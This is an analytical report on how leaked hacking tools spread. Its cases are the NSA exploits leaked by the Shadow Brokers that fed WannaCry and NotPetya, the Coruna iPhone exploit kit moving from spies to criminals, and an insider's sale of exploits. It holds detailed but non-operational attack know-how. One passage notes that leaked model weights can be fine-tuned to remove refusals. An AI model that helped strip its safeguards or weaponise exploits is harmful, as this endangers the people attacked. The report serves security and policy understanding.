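# What Happens to Dangerous Software Capabilities After They Leak

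## What can leak, and how its spread is measured

Some software is dangerous mainly because few people have it. Intelligence agencies write programs that break into phones and office networks, private firms sell such programs to governments, criminals write their own, and AI laboratories train models that can find weaknesses in other people's code. Occasionally an owner loses control of one of these programs or models. The public record of such losses is evidence of how far and how fast a dangerous capability spreads once it is out, and whether anyone can do anything about it.

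A leak is any loss of exclusive control over software or data, except through deliberate publication. The cause can be a thief, an employee who sells files, a company that ships the wrong folder, or a customer who shares files a contract required them to keep confidential. Deliberate publication, such as a company putting a model online for anyone to download, is called a release.

### The terms

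Many attacks on computers start from a vulnerability, a flaw in software that lets someone make it do what its owner does not allow. For example, a web browser might run hidden instructions when it opens a certain page. An exploit is a program that uses the flaw, in this case the rigged page. The payload is the part of the attack that then does the harm, for instance by copying the victim's messages. A patch is an update that removes the vulnerability from the machines that install it, so a phone whose owner ignores updates stays vulnerable. A zero-day is a vulnerability that attackers can use before the software's maker has a fix. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) explains that the name refers to the number of days the maker has had to prepare.

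An exploit kit packages a set of exploits with the code that selects and delivers them. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Coruna* (2026) describes an iPhone kit with 23 exploits. When a phone opened a malicious website, the kit checked the phone's model and iOS version and loaded a matching exploit. In one such attack, Google's analysts found that the final payload searched for cryptocurrency wallets and bank details.

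Source code is the human-readable form of a program, which a programmer can change and rebuild. Malicious programs that share a code base form a malware family, and each member is a variant. *The MalSource Dataset* (2018), a study of malware source code, cites the early example of Agobot and SDBot, two programs for controlling hijacked computers. Their source code was available to others, and numerous variants of both followed.

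A few terms are specific to AI. Weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who has them can run and alter the model. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model such as DeepSeek's R1, but users can reach a closed model such as Anthropic's Claude only through its owner's service. A scaffold is the ordinary software around a model (prompts, tools, memory, a control loop) that lets it work as an agent. A simple scaffold might just pass the model's commands to a computer and return the results. Fine-tuning is further training that changes a finished model's behaviour for a small fraction of the original cost. A hospital might use it to improve a model's medical notes, and someone else might use it to remove the model's refusals. Distillation trains one model on another's answers, so a developer with enough answers from a rival's model can copy some of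 its ability without access to its weights.

### Five kinds of leaked thing

A leak rarely provides everything an attack needs. In *Building a Cyber Force Is Even Harder Than You Thought*, Smeets (2022) divides a state's hacking capability into people, exploits, tools, infrastructure and organisation, and ranks people first. A leak can supply exploits and tools, but the receiver has to provide the rest, which costs money. Smeets reports that the Russian group Fancy Bear spent more than $95,000 on infrastructure for its operation around the 2016 US presidential election. He was writing about military commands, and a criminal gang can do without the lawyers and strategists on his list, but it still needs servers and victims.

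The narrowest thing that can leak is a single exploit, such as EternalBlue, the US National Security Agency (NSA) tool that attackers used in the WannaCry outbreak of 2017. An exploit gives its recipient a way through one flaw in one product. The recipient must still find machines that have the flaw, write or borrow a payload, and set up servers to control it. Often they must also chain the exploit with others to get all the way in. Installing a patch stops the exploit from working on that machine. In a thesis at the US Naval Postgraduate School, Hall (2017) concluded that attack code works only while the flaw is there, and that an attacker can keep reusing it after a victim notices, until a fix is in place.

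A complete toolkit spares its recipient the work of matching exploits to devices. Someone who acquired Coruna did not have to know which exploit suited which phone, but still needed websites, a way to lure people to them, and a payload that fitted their purpose. Patches block a kit's exploits one by one, and Coruna, which covers iOS versions from September 2019 to December 2023, does not work on the latest version. Its techniques are harder to block. Google Threat Intelligence Group warns that the kit's new holders can reuse and modify them with newly found vulnerabilities.

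With malware source code there is often nothing to patch, because the code is usually the payload and gets in through some other flaw or a careless click. Antivirus firms can update their products to recognise the program, but its new owner can then change it. Changing it takes a programmer, and using it takes servers, targets and a way in. *MASCOT* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) gives some idea of the work involved. The team gathered 6,032 pieces of malware source code from public repositories, 2,259 of them in C and C++. Of those 2,259, 627 came with a finished program, and the team built another 766 by following an AI model's suggestions. The other 866 had source code but no working program.

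A leaked scaffold is useless without a model. Whoever obtains it needs either an account with a model's owner, which the owner can close, or an open-weight model and the computers to run it. They also have to choose targets and know enough to tell when the agent has gone wrong. The scaffold's developer can't patch the leaked copies, but the owner of a closed model can monitor its use for misuse.

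Model weights come closest to a complete capability. *Securing AI Model Weights*, by the research organisation RAND (2024), names only two other things a thief would need: computing power and the model's architecture, the structure the weights fit into, which a thief might work out from the weights themselves. RAND put the cost of running a leading model at under half a cent per thousand tokens (roughly 750 words). A thief would avoid the much larger cost of training, which was reportedly $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra.

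Leaked weights can't be patched either. The owner of a closed model can correct a fault for every user at once, but Bengio and colleagues point out that nobody can roll back all the copies of a model once the public has downloaded it, and that users can remove its safeguards by fine-tuning. They also report that criminals and state-linked groups already use AI tools in cyber operations. A leaked model may therefore supply some of the skill that someone using a leaked exploit would need to have already, so lessons from older leaks don't fit weights well.

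Know-how can also leak, but it falls outside these five kinds because nobody can run it. The receiver has to supply the data, computing power and engineers to turn an idea into a model. Know-how is also harder to guard. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) notes that a conversation or a glimpsed screen can be enough to reveal a training technique, often unintentionally. It lists 44 ways to obtain such insights, compared with 38 ways to obtain weights in Irregular's summary of *Securing AI Model Weights*.

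### The routes out, and who receives

In outside theft, an intruder breaks in and copies the files. In an insider sale, someone who works for the owner sells them without a break-in. Peter Williams, a general manager at a US defence contractor, admitted stealing eight exploit components over three years and selling them to a Russian broker, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months* (2026). In a packaging mistake, a company ships internal files inside a public product, which is how the code of Anthropic's agent Claude Code leaked. In a breach of access terms, someone with permission to use a thing passes it on, as happened in 2023 with LLaMA, a model that Meta had shared with approved researchers. Distillation is also a breach when the owner's terms forbid it.

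RAND counts at least one permanent leak, and perhaps two, of a model that ranked among the best of its day. Bengio and colleagues found no confirmed public case of weight theft as of December 2025. Under this distinction, both can be right, because LLaMA leaked through people to whom Meta had given access.

Sometimes nobody ever establishes how the tools leaked. In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing NSA hacking tools. CCDCOE's *The Shadow Brokers publishing the NSA vulnerabilities (2016)*, an entry in a legal reference work from a NATO-accredited research centre, gives two possible origins: a theft from a server the agency used for attacks, or an employee who mistakenly left the tools on a remote computer.

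What happens after a leak probably depends less on the route than on whether the capability passes privately to one recipient or becomes public. A private buyer has every reason to keep quiet, so the maker of the vulnerable software gets no warning and writes no patch, and the capability's owner may not know for years that anything is missing. The buyer may also get some of the seller's expertise. Williams's contracts with the broker provided for further payments in return for follow-on support.

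Public posting gives the files to everyone at once, including defenders, usually with no support. According to the security firm Trellix, a leak of material on FinFisher, a commercial spyware product, made the spyware easier to detect and take apart. Attackers have the same reason to use leaked tools in both cases. *The Theft and Reuse of Advanced Offensive Cyber Weapons Pose A Growing Threat* (Baram, 2018) argues that states and gangs will keep reusing stolen tools because that costs less than finding new flaws.

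### Four measures

*Time to first use* is the number of days between a leak and the first known hostile use of what leaked. The result depends heavily on the starting date. The count can start at the theft, to measure how long the capability was loose, or at the posting, to measure how quickly the public picked it up. Press reports date the loss of the Shadow Brokers' material to 2013, three years before the group published any of it.

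Statistics on ordinary vulnerabilities show how much the choice of measure matters. *State of Exploitation 2026* (Garrity, 2026) counts from the day a flaw enters the public catalogue, as a stand-in for the day defenders learn of it. On that basis, VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) gives a median of 80 days to the first evidence of attack, down from 120 in 2025. The security firm Qualys found an average of minus one day, according to SecurityBrief's *Qualys warns attackers exploit flaws before disclosure* (2026), a sign that attackers exploit some flaws before they are publicly disclosed.

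A median and an average can differ this much because the delays vary so widely. Of the 495 flaws that VulnCheck first listed as exploited in the first half of 2026, attackers had exploited 116 on or before the day of publication, while for 55 the first evidence of exploitation came more than four years later. Even within VulnCheck's data, the trend depends on the measure. The median fell, which suggests that exploitation is getting faster, but the share of flaws exploited by publication day also fell, from about 29% to 23%.

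*The number of independent adopters* is the number of separate groups that have used a leaked capability, so five campaigns by one gang count once. Analysts usually estimate it by comparing code. For example, PortSwigger's *Malware cartographers offer their insights* describes how the firm Intezer compared 80 hacking-tool projects with thousands of malware samples that other researchers had already linked to particular attackers.

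*The kind of change made* to leaked software is a rough guide to how skilled its recipients are. It ranges from no change, to a new payload on an old exploit, to a program rebuilt as a new variant or a model fine-tuned for a new purpose. After the Shadow Brokers' first postings, for example, people adapted a leaked tool for attacking Cisco network equipment to work on newer versions of Cisco's software.

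*Length of survival* is the time from the leak until the capability stops working on real targets or attackers stop using it. A capability can keep working after a patch is published, because the patch protects only the machines that have it installed.

### Why the record misleads

All four measures depend on what somebody noticed and chose to publish. First sightings come late and are often incomplete. Google's analysts captured parts of Coruna in February 2025 but didn't recover the full kit until the end of that year. Some of its exploits target phone software from 2019, so the kit may well have been in use long before outsiders saw it.

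No single observer sees a large share of attacks. VulnCheck counted 495 flaws for which an attack was first reported in the first half of 2026. Those first reports came from 79 organisations, and the most frequent was first for only 70 flaws. VulnCheck's own decoy machines caught attacks on 61. If the leak date is right, a published time to first use is therefore an upper limit on the true time, and the number of known adopters is more likely too low than too high.

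On the other hand, a collection of famous leaks makes leaks in general look worse than they are, because tools that nobody used leave no incident reports. Ordinary vulnerabilities suggest how large the unused share could be. In the first half of 2026, VulnCheck added about 14 flaws to its list of exploited vulnerabilities for every thousand newly published. No comparable figure exists for leaks, because nobody has a full list of them.

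Commercial interests influence which attacks are reported publicly. *A tale of two cybers* (Maschmeyer, Deibert and Lindsay, 2020) compared the public reports of security companies with those of independent research centres. Companies monitor only some threats and publish reports on only some of those, favouring sophisticated attacks on prominent victims. Of 629 commercial reports, 82 mentioned attacks on civil society and 22 were mainly about them. A leaked tool used against activists or small charities could therefore spread widely with little public reporting.

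Counting adopters depends most on telling groups apart, which is where attribution, the work of deciding who was behind an attack, is weakest. Shared code shows that two programs have a common ancestor, but not whether one group or two are behind them. Automatic labels are of limited help. When Li and colleagues submitted 1,161 malicious programs to VirusTotal, a service that collects the verdicts of many antivirus products, under 10% came back with a family name, and about as many were judged harmless.

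Private sales are even harder to track. Google could not establish how Coruna moved from one user to the next. The news site ClearanceJobs noted that even after Williams's conviction, it remained unclear which tools had been sold.

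## The leaked NSA exploits and the worms of 2017

The Shadow Brokers posted their files publicly, so the leak has a known date, which private sales almost never have. The case is also unusual because Microsoft had released a patch for the most dangerous flaw a month before the exploit came out. Two worms (programs that copy themselves from machine to machine without anyone's help) still used that exploit within eleven weeks of the leak.

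### From the first files to the April dump

The Shadow Brokers appeared in mid-August 2016 and offered to auction the "cyber weapons" of the Equation Group, the security industry's name for a hacking team that researchers believe belongs to the NSA. According to the security firm Rapid7, the first files were tools for attacking firewalls made by Cisco, Juniper and Topsec. The tools were genuine, and the makers patched the flaws. The group wanted 1 million bitcoins for the remaining files. It later offered to release them to everyone if the public jointly raised 10,000 bitcoins, but it never received that amount either.

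The identity of the Shadow Brokers is still an open question. The security writer Bruce Schneier mentions in passing that he thinks they were Russian hackers, probably working with a government (*Chinese Hackers Stole an NSA Windows Exploit in 2014*, 2021). CCDCOE lists their purpose as unknown.

On 8 January 2017 the group published a listing of its file directories. *The Story of Jian* (Itkin and Cohen, 2021), a study for the security firm Check Point, points out that the listing showed the group held a series of Windows exploits with names beginning with "Eternal". Microsoft then cancelled its February round of monthly patches and merged it with March's. On 14 March it released an update that fixed the flaws behind the Eternal exploits.

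The NSA had prompted that update by warning Microsoft after agency officials learned of the theft, according to a Washington Post report cited in Goodin's *Fearing Shadow Brokers Leak NSA Reported Critical Flaw To Microsoft*. International Business Times' *WannaCry Ransomware Attack* also takes this account from the Post, so the two articles amount to one source. If the warning followed the January listing, Microsoft had about nine weeks at most to write and test the fix.

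On 14 April the group published the password to an encrypted archive of its remaining Windows tools. The archive held the exploits, a program called FuzzBunch for managing and launching them, and a large set of tools for use after a break-in. Rapid7 told its customers that none of the exploits were zero-days, but Itkin and Cohen later identified one exception, EpMo, which Microsoft fixed without announcement on 9 May. EpMo only helped an intruder already inside a machine gain more control over it. Rapid7 also warned that three of the other exploits would keep working against systems too old to receive patches.

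EternalBlue was the most important of the leaked exploits. It attacks SMB, the protocol that Windows computers use to share files and printers, which is often switched on by default. An attacker can use it to run code on a remote machine without the user opening or clicking anything, which makes it well suited to worms. The leaked tools then install DoublePulsar, a backdoor, which is a hidden program that lets an intruder return and run more code.

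### Counting the first infections

People began using the tools within days. r00t's *DoublePulsar Global Implants* reports that on 18 April, four days after the dump, the security firm Below0Day scanned 5.5 million machines with the file-sharing port open and found DoublePulsar on 30,626 of them. Earlier spying could account for some of those, but the count nearly doubled over the next three days. Trend Micro's *Malware Using Exploits from Shadow Brokers Leak Reportedly in the Wild* describes an "NSA exploit edition" of AES-NI, a ransomware program, which locks victims' files and demands payment. Its activity peaked in the week of 17 to 24 April. Ransomware sellers have reason to boast, so the scans are better evidence than the label, and they put the time to first use at four days or less.

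Researchers could count infections from outside because DoublePulsar answers a certain network message in a recognisable way. They sent the message to machines across the internet and counted the replies. The results that r00t, The Register (2017), SC Magazine and Shodan's *Analyzing Post-WannaCry SMB Exposure* reported are far apart:

| Date in 2017 | Who counted | Machines with DoublePulsar |
|---|---|---|
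| 18 April | Below0Day | 30,626 |
| 20 April | Dan Tentler, using Shodan | 15,196 |
| 21 April | Below0Day | 56,586 |
| 21 April | BinaryEdge | 106,410 |
| 24 April | BinaryEdge | 183,107 |
| 26 April | BinaryEdge | over 344,000 |
| Mid-June | Shodan | 16,206 |

On 21 April, BinaryEdge and Below0Day used the same detection script, but their counts of computers with the DoublePulsar backdoor differed by a factor of almost two. (Silicon UK describes BinaryEdge's method, and r00t describes Below0Day's.) This may be partly because restarting a computer removes DoublePulsar (Help Net Security, *Script for remote DoublePulsar backdoor removal available*), so a machine can drop out of the count and return a day later. Microsoft doubted that even tens of thousands of machines had the backdoor.

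The highest figure, more than 400,000 computers infected with DoublePulsar in about 150 countries before WannaCry, comes from Check Point Research's *Brokers in the Shadows* (2017). The report doesn't explain how the figure was calculated. It refers elsewhere to "worldwide studies" of DoublePulsar, so the number may come from outside scans rather than Check Point's own customers' networks. The figure would be plausible as the next count in BinaryEdge's series, but it is hard to reconcile with the initial count of around 100,000 from Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices. A cautious estimate is that tens of thousands of machines had the backdoor within a week, and perhaps several hundred thousand within a month.

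None of these figures shows how many attackers adopted the leaked tools. Check Point could not tell whether one attacker or many had installed the backdoors, but its own sensors recorded a first large wave of attacks on 21 April, a week after the dump.

### WannaCry and NotPetya

WannaCry began on 12 May, 28 days after the dump and 59 days after the patch. It started in Britain and Spain. It locked the files on each machine it reached, demanded payment in bitcoin, and then searched by itself for more vulnerable machines. Its victims included hospitals, businesses and government offices. CyberScoop's *The leaked NSA hacking tool that will wreak havoc for years* put the total at more than 300,000 computers in more than 150 countries. CyberScoop doesn't explain who counted them or how, but other outlets repeated the 300,000 figure.

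Every one of those machines that ran a supported version of Windows could have had the fix. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, wrote in *The need for urgent collective action to keep people safe online* (2017) that the March update had protected newer systems and those with automatic updates turned on, but that many computers remained unpatched two months later. He conceded that updating can be very difficult in practice for many customers. Microsoft also helped people with versions it no longer supported.

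NotPetya followed on 27 June, 74 days after the dump. By then the patch was 105 days old and WannaCry had made front pages around the world. NotPetya displayed a ransom demand, but the part of the program that should have let victims recover their files was faulty. The program also overwrote the part of the disk that a computer needs to start. Threatpost, which calls it ExPetr, reports that experts thought the attackers had never meant to collect money or restore anything. It also reports a warning from a developer named Erez, who had written a free scanner for the flaw, that a single unpatched machine in a large network is enough to let either worm in.

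Damage estimates are much less reliable than the infection counts. Axios' *China-linked group used NSA hacking tools before they leaked* (2019) says that both attacks caused billions of dollars in damage. Itkin and Cohen put the damage from WannaCry at hundreds of millions. Neither source gives a calculation, and a total depends heavily on whether it covers only ransoms and repairs or also work lost while computers were down. The two figures for WannaCry could easily differ by a factor of ten, so neither is much use for comparing this leak with others.

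### What the adopters changed

Most adopters kept the exploit and replaced the code that ran after it. WannaCry's makers combined a modified version of EternalBlue with a program that looked for the next victim, which turned a tool for entering chosen computers into one that entered any it could find. According to the security firm Cylance, some malware authors wrote their own versions of the leaked exploits, while others packed the original files inside their programs. Cylance's researchers, quoted in Computer Weekly's *Leaked SMB exploits make malware powerful, warns Cylance*, thought using the tools took almost no skill.

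The payloads varied with what each adopter wanted. WannaCry was built for ransom, NotPetya for destruction, and Adylkuzz for mining cryptocurrency on its victims' computers. Miners gain from staying unnoticed, so this kind of use can go on for a long time without making the news. EternalRocks, a worm that researchers saw on 18 May, combined several of the leaked exploits with DoublePulsar and two leaked scanning tools. Its author seems to have wanted a foothold on as many machines as possible for later use.

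Legitimate security workers also helped to spread the exploits by adding them to Metasploit, a free collection of attack tools that companies use to test their own defences and that criminals commonly abuse. Attackers could then get a maintained version of EternalBlue without the Shadow Brokers' archive, so taking the archive offline would have achieved very little.

Cylance found that the leaked EternalBlue worked only on Windows 7 and earlier, because Microsoft had changed the relevant part of Windows 8. Some later versions, including Windows Server 2012 R2, still had the flaw, so there was a reason to adapt the tools. The best-documented extension to newer versions of Windows came in 2016, from a group that had not needed the leaked tools.

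Attackers kept adopting the leaked exploits after news coverage faded. Kaspersky, an antivirus company, blocked more than five million attacks that used the exploits between April and June 2017. ESET, another antivirus company, saw its highest level of EternalBlue use in mid-April 2018, a year after the leak. Windows Report's *Windows 10 is still vulnerable to EternalBlue, the stolen NSA exploit* relays ESET's suggestion that a ransomware campaign called Satan may have caused the peak. Trend Micro's *Putting the Eternal in EternalBlue* found more ransomware using the exploit in 2018 and several coin miners using it in 2019. Some of these were old malware families whose operators had added EternalBlue.

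### The groups that had the tools before

Symantec's *Buckeye* (2019) reports that an espionage group of that name used a variant of DoublePulsar, one of the leaked NSA tools, more than a year before the April 2017 dump. On 31 March 2016 the group used it against a target in Hong Kong. An hour later it attacked an educational institution in Belgium. CERT-EU (2019), the cyber response team of the EU institutions, describes Buckeye as Chinese.

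Buckeye was skilled enough to build its own exploit tool, which Symantec calls Bemstour, and used it to deliver the backdoor. Bemstour relied on two Windows flaws, both unknown to Microsoft at the time. Two of the NSA exploits, EternalRomance and EternalSynergy, used the first flaw. The NSA tools did not use the second, which Microsoft fixed only in March 2019. In September 2016 Buckeye introduced an improved Bemstour that worked on 64-bit computers and newer versions of Windows.

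How Buckeye got the tools is uncertain. Symantec thinks the group most likely recorded an NSA attack as it crossed a network and rebuilt the tools from the recording. Based on the technical evidence, it considers it less likely that the tools came from a poorly secured NSA server or a disloyal insider. Buckeye never used FuzzBunch, which suggests that it had only a small part of the arsenal. The group seemed to disappear in mid-2017, but someone kept using Bemstour and the DoublePulsar variant until at least September 2018.

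The second, earlier case involves a Windows flaw that Microsoft patched in March 2017. Microsoft believed that a Chinese group, APT31, had been exploiting it. Four years later, Itkin and Cohen showed that APT31's exploit, which they named Jian, was a copy of EpMe, an NSA exploit from 2013. Like EpMo, EpMe gives full control to an intruder who already has some access to the machine. The core of Jian has a timestamp from October 2014, and the complete tool dates from May 2015.

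Jian and EpMe share details that two independent authors would be unlikely to both choose. Both programs use the same meaningless pair of characters as the name of a printer driver, and both name a window "h", as the Equation Group had done since at least 2008. Jian also has code for Windows 2000, which never had the flaw. That code made sense in the NSA's version, which shared a module with EpMo, an exploit that did work on Windows 2000. A debugging message in Jian names the wrong type of flaw. Since Jian draws on both the 32-bit and the 64-bit versions of EpMe, Itkin and Cohen conclude that APT31 had the actual files rather than a reconstruction from network traffic. They can't say whether APT31 took the files from an NSA target, a third party's network or the agency's own servers.

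Outsiders had already obtained parts of the NSA's arsenal at least twice before the public leak, so the leak did not end the agency's exclusive control of its tools. It is still the best explanation for the mass use that followed. Symantec identified Buckeye targets in only five places over a year and a half, and the likely purpose each time was to steal information. Within four days of the leak, scanners were finding DoublePulsar on tens of thousands of machines. Buckeye probably had more victims than Symantec knew of, since quiet spying often goes undetected, but a worm on the scale of WannaCry would have been noticed if it had spread in 2016. Neither Symantec nor Check Point found anyone outside the NSA using EternalBlue itself before April 2017.

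A better objection to blaming the leak is that the March patch also revealed the flaw. Attackers can compare a program before and after an update to find what was fixed, and someone might have built a similar exploit from that alone. But this would have taken skill and time, and WannaCry's makers used the NSA's code. The leak probably made the worms appear sooner, though nobody can say by how many months, and made such attacks possible for less skilled attackers.

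### EternalBlue since 2017

A month after WannaCry, Shodan still found 91,081 machines on the open internet that lacked the March patch. According to Kopriva (2022), in *EternalBlue 5 years after WannaCry and NotPetya*, the count was 5,565 by July 2022, which is about 94% lower. Some of these were decoys that researchers had set up to attract attackers, though Kopriva thought they made up well under half. Both counts leave out computers inside office networks, which an outside scan can't detect but a worm can reach once it has infected one machine.

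Infected machines kept attacking long after most people had patched. Rapid7's *NICER Protocol Deep Dive* (2020) reports that about 640,000 internet addresses connected to the firm's decoy file-sharing servers, and Rapid7 thought the vast majority belonged to compromised machines. A worm doesn't need an operator, so old copies keep spreading after their makers lose interest.

WannaCry is still circulating nine years after the patch against EternalBlue. Kaspersky's *IT threat evolution in Q2 2026. Non-mobile statistics* reports that it accounted for 7.14% of the 71,860 users attacked by ransomware between April and June 2026, or about 5,100 users. Only a generic category ranked higher, so WannaCry was the most common named ransomware family. Its share was almost the same in the third quarter of 2025, at 7.08%, according to Kaspersky's *IT threat evolution in Q3 2025. Mobile statistics*. These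 figures cover computers on which Kaspersky's software detected the worm, and a detection is usually an attack that failed. They don't show how many machines are still vulnerable to EternalBlue.

### Should the NSA have reported the flaw earlier?

Schneier writes in *Why the NSA Makes Us More Vulnerable to Cyberattacks* that the US government, most likely the NSA, found the flaw sometime before 2014. It therefore kept the flaw secret for at least three years. According to Washington Post reporting cited in SC Magazine's *Global outcry following NSA's handling of hacking tool which led to WannaCry*, some of the agency's staff had thought the tool so powerful that Microsoft should be told.

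Two days after WannaCry began, Smith compared the leak to the US military having some of its Tomahawk missiles stolen. He wanted an international agreement requiring governments to report vulnerabilities to software makers instead of stockpiling, selling or exploiting them. A government that keeps a flaw secret leaves its own citizens' computers vulnerable too, and it can't guarantee that the flaw will stay secret. That argument holds even though Microsoft had an interest in directing attention to the NSA, since the flaw was in Microsoft's own product.

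The agency's defenders answer that the tool was worth the risk. Unnamed officials called EternalBlue necessary for gathering foreign intelligence, and one former official described the intelligence it produced as "unreal". US officials decide whether to disclose a flaw through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, weighing the danger of leaving it unpatched against the intelligence they expect from it. Michael Rogers, the NSA's director at the time, said that the agency disclosed 91% of the flaws it found. Fortune (2016) reported that Jason Healey, a researcher who studied the process, estimated with moderate confidence that the agency was holding back dozens of flaws, though he had expected hundreds. Neither figure is very reassuring in this case, because EternalBlue was one of the flaws the agency withheld and the figures don't measure how dangerous each flaw is.

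In August 2017, Rick Ledgett, a former deputy director of the NSA, replied to the critics in *No, the U.S. Government Should Not Disclose All Vulnerabilities in Its Possession*, arguing that full disclosure would be dangerous and would not make networks secure. emptywheel's *Rick Ledgett's Straw Malware* (2017) objects that few of his opponents had demanded total disclosure. A similar exchange took place in 2016, before the worms. Dave Aitel and Matt Tait, two former intelligence employees, wrote in Lawfare's *Everything You Know About the Vulnerability Equities Process Is Wrong* that telling an adversary what you know always has a downside, and that the process already harmed intelligence work. Just Security's *The Vulnerability Equities Process Should Consider More than Intelligence Community Needs* answers that the process exists because other people are harmed when a flaw goes unpatched.

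Outsiders can't judge the intelligence value of keeping the flaws secret, because that information is itself secret, but they can judge the risks somewhat better. Buckeye and Jian count against the NSA, because keeping a flaw secret protects a country only while its rivals don't have it, and here rivals had related tools from 2014 and 2016. Lockheed Martin, an American defence company, caught Jian, so APT31 may have used a copied NSA exploit against an American target. There is no public sign that the NSA knew about either group at the time.

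An earlier report would probably have made the outbreaks smaller, but it would not have ruled them out, since NotPetya still infected computers six weeks after WannaCry. The fall from 91,081 exposed machines to 5,565 suggests that several more years would have helped a great deal. However, much of that fall came after WannaCry had frightened people into updating, and a routine patch in 2014 would have had no such publicity. Some old computers would still have been replaced in that time, even without a warning.

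A narrower criticism, that the NSA warned others too late and too quietly after the theft, is easier to support. The Shadow Brokers showed in August 2016 that they had NSA files, but the patch came seven months later. The agency may not have known at first which tools were missing, but the January listing removed most of the doubt. When Microsoft published the fix in March, NSA officials failed to tell the outside world how serious the flaw was, according to the Post. Thieves already had the tool, so its value for spying was nearly gone, and a louder warning would have done the agency little harm.

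## iPhone exploit kits that passed from governments to criminals

Coruna, the iPhone kit with 23 exploits, changed hands privately, unlike the NSA tools, which the Shadow Brokers released to everyone at once. At least three groups used Coruna during 2025, each targeting more people than the one before. A second iPhone kit, DarkSword, spread both privately and publicly within five months. It had several private users before someone posted a copy on a public website in March 2026.

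### Coruna's three known users

An iPhone has several layers of defence, and an attacker needs a chain of exploits to get through them. The first exploit runs code inside the web browser. Later ones break out of the sandbox, the closed-off area where the browser runs, and take over the kernel, the core of the operating system. The Coruna kit contains five complete chains for different versions of iOS.

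Google Threat Intelligence Group captured parts of one exploit chain in February 2025, when a customer of a surveillance company was using it in highly targeted operations. Google named neither the customer nor the company. That summer it found the same framework, with the same exploits, on many hacked Ukrainian websites, including online shops and sites about industrial equipment. The sites served the exploits only to selected iPhone users in one area. Google attributes this campaign to UNC6353, its label for a suspected Russian espionage group.

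By the end of the year the kit was on a very large number of fake Chinese websites, mostly about finance. Google attributes these to UNC6691, a criminal group working from China. One site imitated a cryptocurrency exchange and urged visitors to come back on an iPhone. The sites attacked any vulnerable iPhone, wherever its owner was. iVerify (2026), a phone security company which studied the kit separately, found that the criminals used it mostly on pornography and cryptocurrency sites.

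The criminals' payload was built to find money. It searched pictures for QR codes and notes for words such as "backup phrase" or "bank account", and it could fetch extra modules aimed at particular apps. Google's analysts listed 18 apps, nearly all cryptocurrency wallets. The modules' log messages were in Chinese, and some comments looked as if an AI model had written them. The payload lacked the features that the analysts would expect from a surveillance vendor. The criminals, or whoever supplied them, seem to have kept the exploits and replaced the payload, as WannaCry's makers had done with EternalBlue.

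The change from spying to theft is partly an inference, however, because Google's report describes no final payload from the first two campaigns. In Ukraine, Google's analysts collected only the browser exploits before the server went offline. The narrow choice of victims is the main reason to think the earlier users wanted information rather than money.

Spencer Parker, iVerify's chief product officer, said the attack had affected at least 42,000 devices, a number he called massive for iPhones. Rocky Cole, the company's co-founder, thought the count could grow with further analysis. CyberScoop's *Possible U.S.-developed exploits linked to first known 'mass' iOS attack* (2026) reports the figure without saying how iVerify arrived at it, and the company sells software that detects such attacks. The figure is best read as a rough indication that the attack reached tens of thousands of phones.

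Coruna was already old when the criminals used it. Apple had fixed the flaw behind the kit's newest browser exploit on 22 January 2024, about thirteen months before Google first captured that exploit in use. By the end of 2025, the fake websites could only break into phones that had missed nearly two years of updates. The kit also stopped if it detected Lockdown Mode, an optional high-security setting. Thieves who attack every visitor to a website need only a small share of them to have outdated phones, while a spy who wants one particular minister's phone can't count on it being that far out of date. This may explain why criminals still used a kit that had lost much of its value for spying.

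### The evidence on who built it

The best technical evidence about Coruna's origin comes from Kaspersky, which had been attacked with related code. In June 2023 the company disclosed Operation Triangulation, a spying campaign against the iPhones of dozens of its employees, which it had detected in its office Wi-Fi traffic. The attackers used four zero-days, and Coruna contains exploits for two of those flaws.

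That overlap alone was weak evidence of a connection, because details of both flaws had long been public and other researchers had written their own exploits for them. Kaspersky's technical report therefore compares the programs themselves. One of Coruna's five kernel exploits is an updated version of the one used in Triangulation. The other four share its underlying code, and two of them date from after Kaspersky exposed that campaign.

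The old exploit checks for processors and iOS versions from late 2023, although it could not work on them because Apple had fixed the flaws it used earlier that year. Kaspersky attributes this to the developers adding the checks for the newer exploits and then rebuilding the whole set from shared source code. Someone who had only captured a copy of the Triangulation attack would have had little reason to add these checks to the old exploit, so whoever maintained Coruna up to December 2023 very probably had the original source code.

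In its technical report, Kaspersky assumes that Coruna is an updated version of the framework used "at least to some extent" in Triangulation. In a press release, Kaspersky (2026) is confident that the same author created the kernel exploits in both. The comparison supports the claim about the kernel exploits well, but the claim about the framework as a whole somewhat less.

None of this identifies a country. Russian officials blamed Triangulation on the NSA, which declined to comment. iVerify's case for an American origin rests mostly on Coruna's code, which has extensive notes in native-level English and jokes that reminded Cole of programmers in the US defence industry. He called American origin "a good bet, though certainly not a sure bet", according to Nextgov's *Potential US-built hacking tools obtained by foreign spies and cybercriminals, research says* (2026). *Coruna Exploit* (2026),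 a two-page brief from his company, iVerify, lists the kit as "Built by the United States" in its summary box but uses "very likely" in the text below. Cole's wording fits the evidence better, because people in several allied countries write exploits in native English and jokes in the code are weak evidence of who paid for the work.

Two people who had worked for the US defence contractor L3Harris told the news site TechCrunch that its Trenchant division had developed Coruna, at least in part. Both knew the company's iPhone hacking tools, and both spoke anonymously because they had no permission to discuss their work. Schneier on Security's *Possible US Government iPhone Hacking Tool Leaked* (2026) quotes the TechCrunch passage and introduces it as a report that Coruna is "definitely" American. Two anonymous accounts can't support that much certainty, particularly when "in part" might mean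 anything from one exploit to nearly all of them. They are still the most direct public evidence about who made the kit, and the company they name is known to have lost exploits to a Russian buyer.

### Peter Williams and Operation Zero

Trenchant sells hacking tools only to the US government and its allies. It grew out of two Australian firms that L3Harris bought in 2018. Peter Williams, who had worked for Australia's signals intelligence agency, joined one of its predecessors by 2016 and became Trenchant's general manager in October 2024. By then he had been selling its exploits for two and a half years.

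Trenchant kept its sensitive code on a network with no connection to the internet, but Williams was a manager with permission to use it. He copied files from the network in Washington and Sydney to a portable drive. He then moved them to his own computer, removed whatever pointed to him or the company, and sent them to the buyer. Zero Day's *Trenchant Exec Who Sold His Employer's Zero-Day Exploits to Russian Buyer Sentenced* reports, citing court records, that when FBI agents interviewed Williams in July 2025, he told them a thief had most likely used a portable drive because this would set off no alarms. He later admitted that he had done this himself.

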